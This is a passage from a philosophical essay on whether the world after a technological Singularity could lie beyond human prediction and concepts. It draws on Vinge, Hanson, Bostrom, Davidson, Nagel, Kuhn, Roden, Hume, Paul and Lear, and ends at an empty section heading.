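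So the consequence Bostrom described follows only if people know nothing at all about the effects of their choices. Even then, it doesn't show that the claim is incoherent, because a world in which nobody can aim at a good future would be bleak but not contradictory. It would be inconsistent, though, for one person to believe both that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity and that people should choose their actions now for the sake of that world. Vinge came close to this in his reply to Hanson, where he kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable but also wrote that speculating about them would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

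Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends holding something like both beliefs. It argues that people can expect profound changes without being able to say what they will be, and that this uncertainty is no reason to wait. It compares the situation to one in which a terrorist has connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger. But people who live near a nuclear bomb know what will happen if it goes off, which is why disconnecting the trigger is urgent. If they knew nothing at all about the device, they would have no more reason to disconnect it than to protect it. The defence therefore works for someone who thinks the outcome could well be terrible, but such a person already knows something about it.

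Sandberg distinguished several meanings of "the singularity", such as a date beyond which prediction fails and a point at which growth starts to slow. The one that worried him most was the transformation of humanity into something completely different and unknowable. He said many discussions stopped at the remark that nobody can predict anything about that world. Hanson repeated the complaint in a passage that Vinge quoted, comparing the remark to the way Christians end inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg also thought the idea made people feel helpless, because it presented the event as inevitable and all-powerful.

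This objection is to a habit of talk, and it does not show that the claim is incoherent, because a coherent claim can also encourage a bad habit. Saying "It is the will of God" ends a conversation about an earthquake because it fits every earthquake equally well, but most people would call that untestable or unhelpful rather than incoherent. Theology offers a closer parallel, though Sandberg did not draw it. Augustine noticed that Christians should not even call God inexpressible, because doing so expresses something about him. Anyone who makes the strong claim has the same difficulty in stating what the claim is about.

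### Counting likenesses

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a 1972 essay that saying two things are similar tells a listener almost nothing until the speaker adds in what respect. His example was luggage at an airport. A bystander may sort the cases by colour and shape, but the pilot cares what they weigh and the passengers care where they are going. Both sides of the Singularity dispute nonetheless speak as if it were clear what it means for one event to be like another.

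The obvious way to measure overall similarity is to count the features that two things share. Suppose we compare the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution and the Singularity, and count membership in any group of these events as a feature. Being "either farming or the Singularity", for example, is a feature that those two share. The three events form eight possible groups, including the empty one. Any two events appear together in exactly two of these groups, their own pair and the group of all three. By this count, the Singularity resembles farming exactly as much as the Industrial Revolution does.

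The result holds for any number of objects. With n objects there are 2ⁿ groups. A group containing two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² groups. Among ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 groups. The physicist Satosi Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a swan's chick resembles a duckling as much as two ducklings resemble each other.

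Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion absurd and looks for the faulty assumption behind it. The fault might lie in how the proof deals with infinity, or in the assumption that every predicate, however artificial, stands for a real property. The philosopher David Lewis rejected the second assumption. In a passage quoted in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, he distinguished abundant properties, which can be as arbitrary as one likes, from sparse ones, and held that only shared sparse properties make things alike. For example, belonging to the class of ravens and writing desks doesn't make a raven similar to a writing desk.

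The theorem counts first against the proponent. If every grouping counts, the Singularity has exactly as much in common with farming as anything else does, so nothing can be unlike everything else. "Unlike anything else" then has to mean unlike in the respects that matter, and the proponent must say which those are. But the theorem also means that the critic can't refute the claim just by pointing to some likeness. The Singularity would be like other events in being an event, in having causes and in coming after 1900, but these likenesses are nearly as trivial as the one between the raven and the desk, and they don't help anyone decide what to expect.

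Vinge did specify a basis for comparison, the intelligence of the leading players, and on that basis nothing since the rise of humankind is a good match for the Singularity. Someone who cares about how fast the economy grows will see the rise of farming and industry as closely similar to it. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler proposes the term "intelligence revolution", by analogy with the agricultural and industrial ones, and adds that merely being unique would not deserve a special word, since the Second World War and the moon landings were unique too. Each of these choices is consistent. They differ in which features they treat as grounds for drawing conclusions from one case to another, and counting features can't settle which are.

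### The weak reading

Lee, a technology writer, argued against the idea in 2008 by saying that people are already surrounded by small singularities and get on with one another all the same. His fiancée had gone to medical school, and he no longer understood most of what she discussed with other students. His grandfather could barely send an email and found nearly everything about Lee's profession a mystery. Lee also thought that someone in 1850 could not have predicted the early twentieth century, nor someone in 1930 the 1960s, nor someone in 1975 the year 2000.

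These examples show that ignorance of the future is ordinary, but not that the degree of ignorance stays the same. The gaps between Lee's dates shrink from about fifty years to about thirty and then to twenty-five, and he granted that faster technology might bring the limit of prediction a little closer. He chose the dates as illustrations, so the shrinking gaps don't prove that this is happening. But the weak claim compares the future with the present, so it isn't true of every period just because every period contains surprises.

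Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, argued that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, the stock market is a "rolling singularity", and so is much of the weather. A reader replied that people can predict a great deal about both. Share prices rise over the long run, and their swings follow known patterns. People who disagree about global warming differ by a few degrees, not a million. The reader took Vinge to mean something much more extreme, that beyond the Singularity people can do no better than assign equal probability to every possibility. If the possibilities were extinction, stagnation, a boom and a single world power, each would get 25 percent. In the 1998 discussion by Finney and colleagues, Mitchell Porter had joked that he listed the possibilities, flipped a coin and so found out what would really happen at the Singularity.

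On this reading the claim does single out one event, because nobody in 1975 should have spread belief so evenly when thinking about 2000. But this reading is also closer to the other half of the dilemma. If the odds stay even whatever people do, then nobody has a reason to prefer one course of action to another, which is Bostrom's objection. The reader who defended Vinge avoided this by adding that people could act to make some predictions more likely to come true. But someone who knows which actions would do that is no longer completely ignorant.

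Replying to other readers, Szabo said that few people in the 1440s could have imagined a society in which most people could read. He called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". This supports his opponents' view more than his own. If nobody in the 1440s expected printing to upset their forecasts, then people are doing something new when they name, decades ahead, the invention that will upset theirs. They can forecast without contradiction that forecasts will fail, as meteorologists do when they decline to say whether it will rain in a month's time.

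Tyler grants that the far future is hard to predict, but he argues that the prediction horizon marks no particular event, because different things become unpredictable at different distances and the horizon recedes as people approach it. He also thinks that forecasts are getting better, because data, models and computers are improving faster than the world is becoming complicated. If a model does break down, he says, that is a fault in the model, not a future event. His example is the theory of black holes, where he takes the singularity to be a flaw in the physics of the 1950s.

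Forecasters could tell a receding horizon from a wall by how far ahead their forecasts reach. If useful forecasts always reach 20 years ahead, the horizon lies at 2040 for someone in 2020 and at 2050 for someone in 2030. If there is a wall at 2060, forecasts might reach 40 years ahead in 2020, but they could reach only 30 in 2030 and only 10 in 2050. Close to a wall, the reach of forecasts shrinks by one year every year. Vinge's "opaque wall" was of this kind, because he attached it to an event, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Tyler may well be right that no such shrinking will occur. If so, the claim about the wall is false, but it makes sense and people could find evidence against it.

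In the 1998 discussion, Michael Lorrey suggested that the horizon recedes. As people approach the Singularity, he wrote, their own intelligence grows, so they see further ahead, still think of themselves as human, and never reach it. Vinge's message on the words "horizon" and "singularity", dated three days later, contains an answer. He agreed that "augmented participants might take it in stride", but doubted that they would still be the same people. Lorrey's argument assumes that they would be. For people whose intelligence does not grow, the horizon need not recede.

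The critics' most general argument predates the word "Singularity". In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but people cannot predict by scientific methods how their knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. They therefore cannot predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper thought this held for any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, since none can predict its own future results.

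If Popper is right, the future has been unpredictable in this sense for as long as knowledge has been growing, and the Singularity would add nothing new. But his argument, like Yudkowsky's about predicting Deep Blue, concerns only the content of a discovery or a move. A person can still predict that chemists will find a better battery without knowing how to build one, and Popper allowed that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, similarly defended putting probabilities on outcomes.

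Popper's argument also doesn't address Vinge's claim that the products of superhuman minds would stay hard to understand even after they had arrived. It explains only why nobody can have future knowledge in advance. Physicists in 1850 could not have predicted quantum mechanics, but physicists learned it within a few years of its discovery, and students learn it now.

### Whether the moderate claim escapes

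By the end of the 1998 exchange, Vinge was defending little more than the moderate claim. He remarked that most people who objected to his ideas doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas these commentators objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He also described a kind of superhuman that he found "fairly imaginable". Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person, but a vast number of unconscious processes would sort and compare information, and the conscious part would experience the results as extraordinarily good intuition. People already depend on such processes, for example when a solution comes to them in the bath.

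Once Hanson had accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", he had little success moving the discussion to timing, because the participants kept bringing in their own ideas of what the Singularity was. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" to Vinge's message of 16 September, which left the form of the posthuman world open. He had concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but was not willing to defend them.

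Hanson's summary leaves out Vinge's point that progress would become harder to understand, and a change can be big without being hard to understand. If the summary were complete, the critics' weak reading would be right, since big changes are nothing new. Vinge's own side did not always keep to the milder point about understanding either. In *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of the talk about futures without a Singularity, Brand again called the other side of the Singularity "unknowable".

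The moderate claim avoids the contradictions of the strong one. It assumes that present concepts such as mind, progress and understanding will still apply after the Singularity. Analogies with animals are a fair way to explain it, because it doesn't say that the Singularity is beyond comparison. It also leaves people with a reason to try to influence the Singularity. Bostrom, who rejected radical unpredictability, allowed that posthumans might be incomprehensible in one way. People might know, for instance, that future minds had rearranged matter to produce as much pleasure as possible, but be unable to imagine what that pleasure felt like. They could still usefully predict much of what those minds would do.

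The moderate claim isn't true of every period either. Lee could have understood his fiancée's lectures if he had gone to medical school too, and his grandfather could have learned to use the web. But two of the critics' examples are harder to dismiss. Lee also pointed out in 2008 that Google performed calculations that no human could reproduce or understand in detail. Sullivan, in one of the messages by Finney and colleagues, argued that the Singularity had already happened, because companies can build things that are too large for one mind to understand. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. If exceeding any one person's understanding is a difference in kind, that difference came with the airliner or the search engine, and superhuman minds would only bring more of it.

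To answer this, a defender has to say what "in kind" means. She can't mean merely that no individual understands the whole machine, because that is also true of a 747, where every part has an engineer who can explain it and colleagues who can check the explanation. She needs a machine with some part that no engineer can explain in this way, and that no group of people could explain even with good teachers and unlimited time. Google's calculations in 2008 don't clearly meet that condition, since people had written the program and could explain its rules, though not why it ranked one particular page above another. The condition isn't contradictory, and a critic who rejects it has to argue that no machine could ever meet it.

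## Whether an event can lie beyond all human concepts and experience

The critics' dilemma shows that anyone who describes the Singularity is already applying some concepts to it, but those concepts may capture very little of it. A defender could grant that people must use ordinary words to refer to the event and still hold that nearly everything about it lies outside any concept they have or could have. Philosophers debated a similar idea long before Vinge wrote, because many of them believed that people in other cultures and periods thought in ways no outsider could put into words.

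### Davidson on languages nobody can translate

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts through which people organise and describe their experience. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make good sense of the idea that two schemes could differ so much that nothing said in one could be restated in the other. He noticed that people who made this claim undermined it with their own examples. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, wanted to show that Hopi, a Native American language, could not be "calibrated" with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Even the usual metaphor of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common map on which to mark where each viewer stands.

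Davidson starts his argument by tying conceptual schemes to languages. If two people have different schemes, their languages must differ too. A French speaker and an English speaker can still share a scheme, since both can say that it is raining and a translator can turn either sentence into the other. Two schemes therefore differ only if translation between their languages fails. Nobody can compare schemes without using a language, because a person who gave up language would also lose the ability to think.

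Davidson then considered total failure, in which no significant range of sentences in one language has a translation in the other. He believed that any evidence that people could not interpret a creature's noises would also be evidence that the noises were not speech, but he wanted an argument for this rather than dismissing the case at once. He noted that speech requires very exact beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright intends to present himself as believing exactly that. If explorers found creatures that hum at one another, they might learn that the hum rises in pitch when the weather turns cold. But before they could say that one creature was denying a rumour that another had spread, they would have to find a hum that means "no", and by doing so they would have begun to translate.

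Davidson questioned whether a chain of translations could show that a language existed which we could not translate ourselves. In his example, people can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian is too different from English for anyone to translate it directly. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. She might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood that sentence correctly.

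Believers in untranslatable languages therefore need another test of what counts as a language, and Davidson examined the two he found in their metaphors. Some said that a scheme organises reality or experience. But a person can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Likewise, a language can organise experience only by picking out particular items in it, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, and that already makes it much like ours. Others said that a scheme fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply true. On this test, a foreign scheme would be largely true but untranslatable.

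Davidson doubted that anyone understands "true" well enough to apply it to a language we cannot translate. The logician Alfred Tarski had required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The left-hand side names the German sentence and the right-hand side translates it. We could not write the right-hand side for any sentence of a language we could not translate. Davidson thought that Tarski's condition captured how people use the concept of truth, so he saw little hope of separating truth from translation. Much of the later criticism is aimed at this step.

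That left partial failure, where some sentences translate and others don't. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts has to work out both what they mean and what the speaker believes. Davidson's example is a man who sees a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. The man may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" in an unusual way. If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, the second explanation is more likely. His listener can weigh the two only by assuming that he sees a boat, that it has masts and that he is talking about it. Davidson called this policy of assuming that others are right about most things "charity", and held that interpreters have no choice about it.

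An interpreter can therefore identify a disagreement only against a background of shared belief, and no evidence requires her to call it a difference of concepts rather than opinion. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. He did not conclude that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme, because he thought that if it makes no sense to call schemes different, it makes no sense to call them the same either.

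### Why an event is not a language

One version of the strong claim holds that minds after the Singularity will think in concepts that have nothing in common with ours. If Davidson is right, this version fails, because nobody could have evidence that those minds were thinking. An observer would see matter moving in complicated patterns and would have no more reason to call it thought than to call a thunderstorm thought.

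But the strong claim is about an event and the world that follows it, and describing an event is different from interpreting a speaker. A translator has to find words that match the speaker's, while someone describing an earthquake needs only words of her own that are true of it. If a silent machine covered the Moon with mirrors in nine days, a child could describe what it had done, even if no one ever learned why it did so or whether it had a language. Conversely, an event can be hard to describe even when there is no speaker to interpret, as physicists find with what happens at the centre of a black hole.

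Davidson contrasted P. F. Strawson's talk of different worlds with Kuhn's. Strawson invited readers to imagine worlds very different from this one. People do this by keeping the meanings of their words fixed and changing which sentences are true, as when a novelist describes a country where iron floats and nobody dies. Kuhn wrote that scientists on either side of a revolution live in different worlds, but he meant that they bring different concepts to the same world. Most of what Vinge foresaw, including minds that copy and merge, would belong to a world of Strawson's kind, which would be astonishing but can be described in present words. The strong claim is true only if no way of marking present sentences true or false could capture anything about what happens.

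Davidson's argument does not by itself rule out an event beyond all human concepts. He argued that we could translate whatever any speaker states. To conclude that we could state every fact about an event, a critic would also have to assume that each fact is one that a speaker of some language could state. That assumption is not obviously true, because an event might have features that no speaker of any language will ever find words for. Davidson's argument is about what makes a creature a speaker, so it does not bear on such features.

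### Truths too hard for people

Thomas Nagel thought it likely that there are truths beyond any concept humans could acquire. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argued against the opposite view, which he attributed to Davidson among others. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, calls this opposite view the conceivability thesis and states it as the claim that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. "Possibly" includes things we could learn to conceive. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of it falling, but they could learn to, so snow is possibly conceivable by them. The thesis rules out only things that we would need dramatically better faculties to conceive.

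Nagel asked his readers to consider people who keep a mental age of nine throughout their lives. The rest of us can see that there are many truths these people cannot understand. There could also be beings who stand to us as we stand to those people, and they might grasp truths that we cannot. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books used a dog's inability to understand calculus to make the same point about advanced physics. Nagel found it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains nothing beyond the reach of human thought.

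As Edward reconstructs it, the reply from Nagel's opponents depends on the premise that if even one of our general concepts applies to a thing, then we could acquire concepts that represent all of its properties. When Nagel speaks of truths we could never conceive, he applies general concepts of ours to them, such as truth and existence. Edward complains that Nagel shows only that the premise goes against common sense, and never answers the reasons philosophers have offered for it. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, but the premise needs a great deal of support. If a biologist knows that an unknown species lives in a deep trench, she knows that it exists and is alive, but it doesn't follow that she can or can't learn the rest.

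Something can lie beyond a mind that has every concept needed to state it, as Edward's own example shows. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show how on the board, but the child cannot follow. Tests show that the child never will, except in simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only the concepts of a king, a move and checkmate, all of which the child has.

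Edward uses this example to answer Nagel's charge against Davidson, but it also weakens the link between Davidson's argument and the Singularity. Even if people could translate every sentence a superintelligence might produce, they might not understand the translation, because it could run to a billion pages or depend on more conditions than a reader could keep in mind at once. Davidson's argument therefore counts against the strong claim as applied to minds and their languages, but it barely affects the moderate claim.

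### Martians and logical aliens

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson attacked Davidson more directly in a 1987 paper on anthropocentrism and truth. According to *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006), he began with cats, which can probably manage a few simple thoughts but lack the kind of brain that could deal with complex numbers. He argued that evolution could likewise produce creatures whose thoughts lie as far beyond us as ours lie beyond cats. He imagined Martians who speak fluent English about everyday matters and report that only their "more jejune expressions" have English equivalents. Human language might then correspond to a small part of the Martian language, and we could not translate the rest.

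Williamson posed a dilemma for Davidson. If only what humans can translate can be true, then Davidson's supposedly general account of truth is really about the abilities of one species. If there are truths beyond what humans can translate, and any speaker can still grasp every truth, then every speaker is potentially omniscient, which seems absurd.

This case avoids Davidson's question about the Saturnian because the Martians share many beliefs with us and discuss them in our language. We would therefore have ordinary grounds to believe what they said about their other vocabulary. We could check their honesty on matters we understand, and watch them build things that they said depended on the ideas we could not follow.

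In one of his two replies on Davidson's behalf, Mantykoski accepts that every speaker is potentially omniscient and denies that this is absurd, so long as "potentially" means "in principle". Davidson had argued that creatures without language have no thoughts. If so, the gap between a cat and a person differs in kind from the gap between a person and a Martian, because people and Martians both have language and cats don't. The Martians differ from us in intelligence, which comes in degrees. Many English speakers could never understand an article on quantum chromodynamics or grasp what mathematicians mean by a "Hausdorff space", yet both expressions belong to English. The Martians could likewise add their words to English, and those words would then be part of our language even if no human could ever use them properly.

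The other reply is to suppose that the Martians are ahead of us just as we are ahead of cats, and have something that is to language what language is to purring. Mantykoski calls it "superlanguage", and answers that it would not be a language, because speakers would not use it to express truths. He admits that we have no idea what it would be.

Neither reply helps a critic of the Singularity much. On the first, there could be concepts that no human will ever grasp, though we could grasp them in principle. A defender of the moderate claim can accept that qualification, since she is talking about people with the brains they have. The second reply protects Davidson's theory by denying that the Martians' activity is strictly a language, but people watching the results of superlanguage appear in the sky would be just as bewildered even if they knew it wasn't one.

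A related dispute is whether there could be logical aliens, beings whose thought does not follow our logic or whose words and actions we could not make sense of. The German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, and called this a previously unknown kind of madness. Many philosophers since have argued, without relying on observation, that such beings are impossible. *On being "Other-minded"* (2003) traces this denial to Davidson and argues that it rests on a distorted picture of communication that overemphasizes knowledge and objectivity. The paper instead draws on Wittgenstein's later work to explain how people come to understand one another through action and social life, with no limits fixed in advance on what we can understand.

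If nobody can fix the limits of intelligibility in advance, a critic can't rule out unintelligible aliens, and a proponent can't claim that a particular alien will remain unintelligible. People would have to meet the aliens and try to understand them.

### Referring to what nobody grasps

In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, Colin McGinn, a philosopher best known for the view that human minds are closed to certain concepts, argues that we cannot conceive of what an alien conceptual scheme would be like. To think about the concept of red, a person needs the concept of red, so anyone who could think about the aliens' concepts would already share them. Someone who doesn't share them can only point at an alien and say "that scheme", which McGinn considers an empty act of reference and not a thought. He compares this to Hume's view of causal necessity, on which people who use the term "causal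 necessity" may refer to something real but don't grasp what it is. McGinn allows that alien schemes may exist, but he doubts that we are even entitled to call them "conceptual".

People often refer to things by description, which falls between sharing a concept and pointing blindly. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had never seen Neptune, but he could refer to it as the body whose pull explained the irregular motion of Uranus. The description contained little detail, but it was enough for other astronomers to know where to aim a telescope. The phrase "whatever a superintelligence would discover" works the same way. Someone who uses it need not understand any of the discoveries, but she knows that they must be true, since nobody can discover what is false, and that a mind could find them out.

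A description can have a clear meaning even if nothing fits it. In 1859, Le Verrier tried to explain a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet closer to the Sun, which others named Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Likewise, understanding the phrase "the event after which nobody can follow what happens" doesn't show that such an event could happen, let alone that it will.

In mathematics, we can reason about something that no description in a given language picks out. The language of arithmetic has finitely many symbols, so we can list all its descriptions from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. We keep only the descriptions that pick out exactly one number between 0 and 1, and write each of those numbers as an endless decimal. We can then construct a new number whose first decimal place is 6 if the first number on the list has a 5 there,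 and 5 otherwise. We choose its second place by applying the same rule to the second place of the second number, its third by applying it to the third place of the third, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so no description in the language of arithmetic picks it out.

We still know something about this number. Its digits are all 5s and 6s, so it lies between five ninths and two thirds. The language of arithmetic cannot describe it, but English can, as in the recipe above, because English has words for the descriptions of arithmetic as well as for numbers.

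A defender of the strong claim must show that the Singularity would escape every possible extension of human language, because an event that present vocabulary can't describe in detail might still be described later. People coin words, and a future language may be to English as English is to the language of arithmetic. She must also show that even general statements about the Singularity, similar to the one about five ninths and two thirds, would fail. But "the event that no human language could ever describe" is itself a general description in English. The most she can consistently say is that people will never have anything except thin descriptions of the Singularity, which is a version of the moderate claim.

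### Kuhn's later view

Writers who call the Singularity incommensurable with the past usually have Kuhn in mind. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Kuhn in 1981 that it was "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length. This objection resembles the critics' dilemma. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, agrees that it would be incoherent to explain a word's meaning in English and then conclude that English cannot express it, but he denies that Kuhn did this. The languages that fail to match are the special vocabularies of two theories, each only a small part of a natural language such as English. A historian can use the rest of English to explain both vocabularies and to show that a term in one has no equivalent in the other. Feyerabend did this when he defined the medieval term "impetus" and then showed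 that nobody could construct the definition from Newton's principles.

Kuhn called his claim "local" incommensurability. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he stressed that most of the words two incommensurable theories share mean the same in both, and that trouble arises only for a small group of terms that people define through one another. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis had been local from the beginning, so this was not a retreat.

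Kuhn also distinguished translating a language from learning it. A historian may at first find parts of an old chemistry book meaningless. If she persists, she learns its language much as a child learns a first language, but she may still be unable to translate it into modern terms. Sankey gives the example of "dephlogisticated air", an eighteenth-century term for air with its phlogiston removed, phlogiston being the substance that burning things supposedly release. No expression in modern chemistry means the same, because modern chemists don't believe in phlogiston. Yet chemists sometimes used the term to refer to oxygen, and anyone can learn to recognise when they did.

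Kuhn repeatedly rejected the claim that incommensurable theories cannot be compared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Scientists can ask which theory is more accurate, simpler or broader in scope, although they may weigh these merits differently and reasonably disagree. Feyerabend thought that an experiment could even decide between incommensurable theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Einstein used the kinetic theory, on which heat is the movement of molecules, to predict the random character of the jittering, and observations confirmed his prediction. This counted in favour of the kinetic theory over an older science of heat, even though Feyerabend believed that the two theories meant different things by "temperature".

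One part of Kuhn's later work is more useful to a proponent. He came to believe that certain statements can be made or understood only after someone has introduced a particular theory. A scholar in 1600 could not have wondered whether oxygen has eight protons. Similarly, there may be statements about the world after the Singularity that nobody can now frame even as questions. But this was true before every scientific revolution, and people learned the new statements afterward. Kuhn's work gives no reason to think anyone would be unable to learn the next ones. To argue that people couldn't learn them, a proponent has to rely on the limits of human intelligence, as Nagel and Williamson did.

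### Roden on what posthumans could be

The British philosopher David Roden, who takes Vinge as his starting point, goes further than most in refusing to say what might succeed humanity. In his account, people belong to a larger system of interdependent parts that includes their domestic animals, cities, phones and toothbrushes. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, defines a posthuman as a being that descends from some part of that system but has ceased to belong to it through technical change, or as a descendant of such a being. "Descendant" here includes machines and uploaded minds as well as children. The definition does not depend on a posthuman's abilities or specify what it would be like inside. It might be a swarm with no sense of self, or a being that has given up language for a richer way of thinking without anything like sentences.

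Roden thinks nobody can work out the details of posthuman life beforehand. Until someone has a working example of the relevant technology, people can't be sure it is possible, and even then they may be able to learn its effects only by letting the process run. He concludes that anyone who wants to judge posthuman life has an interest in seeing it come about, or in becoming posthuman.

Roden also replies to Davidson in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, arguing that Davidson's reasoning shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not that humans could interpret them. An intermediate being might be able to, such as one that could think both in sentences and in the posthuman way.

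If reasoning alone sets no limits to what posthumans could be, we can't use it to rule out that they would be beyond all our concepts, but that alone gives us no grounds for believing they would be. Similarly, someone who draws a card from a deck she has never examined can't rule out that it is blank, but that gives her no reason to think it is. Roden rejects the idea that human beings have a fixed essence, and infers that there is no fixed set of things that are by nature closed to them. He therefore sees no grounds for holding that posthumans would be uninterpretable in principle, though particular people might well fail to understand particular posthumans. This agnosticism counts as much against confidently claiming that posthumans would be beyond all human concepts as against confidently denying it.

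His later work moves closer to the strong claim. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, introduces "hyperplastic" agents, which can change their own bodies in as fine detail as they like without losing the ability to make more changes. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can infer either from the other. On this assumption, a hyperplastic agent about to alter itself could never work out what it would believe or want afterwards. Concepts such as belief and desire would be no use to it, and Roden argues that we could not interpret it, or perhaps even recognise it as an agent.

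The argument depends heavily on the assumption about mental and physical states, which many philosophers reject, and Roden allows that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like this one. What the agent could say about itself also differs from what others could say about it. A chess program has no concept of wanting, but its opponents predict its moves quite well by supposing that it wants to protect its king. Roden could answer that a chess program stays the same from one move to the next, whereas a hyperplastic agent might change too quickly for anyone to find a pattern. Even so, people would know that it was changing and that it could still change.

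Roden sees that if there could be agents that nobody could recognise as agents, it becomes unclear what the word "agent" adds. When he removes the remaining conditions from the idea of agency, he finds that his own definition no longer tells anyone how to identify a posthuman when one appears. He then has something like the strong claim, but only because he has given up the means of saying what it is about.

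### What experience teaches and what reasoning adds

The strong claim covers both prior experience and prior reasoning, and it is much more plausible for experience.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that all simple ideas are copies of impressions, by which he meant sensations and feelings. His example, in the *Treatise* of 1739, was that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. People can combine ideas they already have, as when they imagine a golden mountain, but they can't invent a new simple idea. Hume admitted one exception. Someone who has seen every shade of blue except one, and who looks at the others arranged in order, would notice the gap and might imagine the missing shade. If posthuman minds had sensations that humans have never had, then on Hume's view people couldn't imagine those sensations.

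People could still reason about an event that lay beyond their concepts and experience. Mantykoski describes a community of colour-blind people who can't tell red from green and have a single word, "gred", for everything that is either colour. If visitors kept finding ripe strawberries among the leaves at a glance, the colour-blind people would have good evidence that the difference was real. Similarly, physicists who have never seen ultraviolet light know its wavelength and that it burns skin.

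The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that involve such experiences in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. All their friends have accepted, and say that they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. Paul argues that a person can't work out the expected value of accepting from what life as a vampire would be like, because she can't know what it would be like, and becoming one may change her preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. One of her suggestions is to choose based on whether one wants to discover the new life, whatever it turns out to be.

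In these cases, people can know most of the facts about an experience beforehand, even though they can't imagine what it will be like. A woman expecting her first child can't imagine how she will feel about it, but she knows that it will need feeding in the night, and she can look up what it will cost and read surveys of how satisfied other parents are. Paul doubts that such surveys can settle the question for one individual, but she does not suggest that they are meaningless.

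The American philosopher Jonathan Lear described a deeper loss in *Radical Hope* (2006). Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of what is now Montana, told a biographer about his life up to the disappearance of the buffalo and then said, "After this nothing happened." Yet he went on to farm, run a shop and travel to Washington to defend his people's land. Lear asks what it would take for the remark to be true.

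His answer concerns acts that made sense only within the old way of life. A Crow warrior would plant a decorated stick in the ground in battle to declare that he would not retreat beyond it. Once the Crow lived on a reservation and the American government had ended war between the tribes, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but nothing he did could count as making that declaration. Lear argues that the loss spread to ordinary acts such as cooking, which had been part of preparing people to hunt and fight and was now only a way of staying alive. Many of the words that had mattered most for deciding how to live no longer applied to anything anyone could do, although the words kept their meanings and the Crow were no less intelligent than before.

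Lear's example is the best historical support for Vinge's suspicion that the ordinary frame of good and evil might not fit a new era. Yet the Crow had imagined some of the change beforehand. When Plenty Coups was about nine, he dreamed that the buffalo vanished and spotted animals took their place, and that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where a chickadee lived. The elders took the spotted animals to be the white people's cattle and the storm to be the ruin of the tribes that resisted. They advised the Crow to imitate the chickadee, which they admired for listening and learning from others. The Crow allied themselves with the United States and kept part of their land, though far less than the treaty of 1851 had recognised as theirs. They could not say what a good life would be after the buffalo had gone, but they were committed to finding one, which Lear calls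 "radical hope".

A proponent of the strong claim can reply that parents, visitors who could see red and tribes further east had already been through the change and could report on it, whereas no one has yet lived after a Singularity. Hume considered something like this in his *Enquiry* of 1748, while discussing whether anyone could infer the nature of God from the existence of the universe. He wrote that if an effect were entirely singular, and did not belong to any known kind, he did not see how anyone could form a conjecture about its cause. The same would presumably apply to inferring the effects of an entirely singular cause. But the Singularity, as its proponents define it, begins when someone builds or becomes a mind more capable than its makers. Minds and inventions are known kinds, and so is the growth of a child who comes to understand more than its parents.

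## Whether human minds could follow a greater intelligence

Lee could have learned to follow his fiancée's talk about medicine, but a goldfish could not, however many lectures it heard. The moderate claim is much stronger if people trying to follow a superintelligence would be like the goldfish than if they would be like Lee. To tell which is more likely, we need to know why the goldfish could not learn.

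### Language as a threshold

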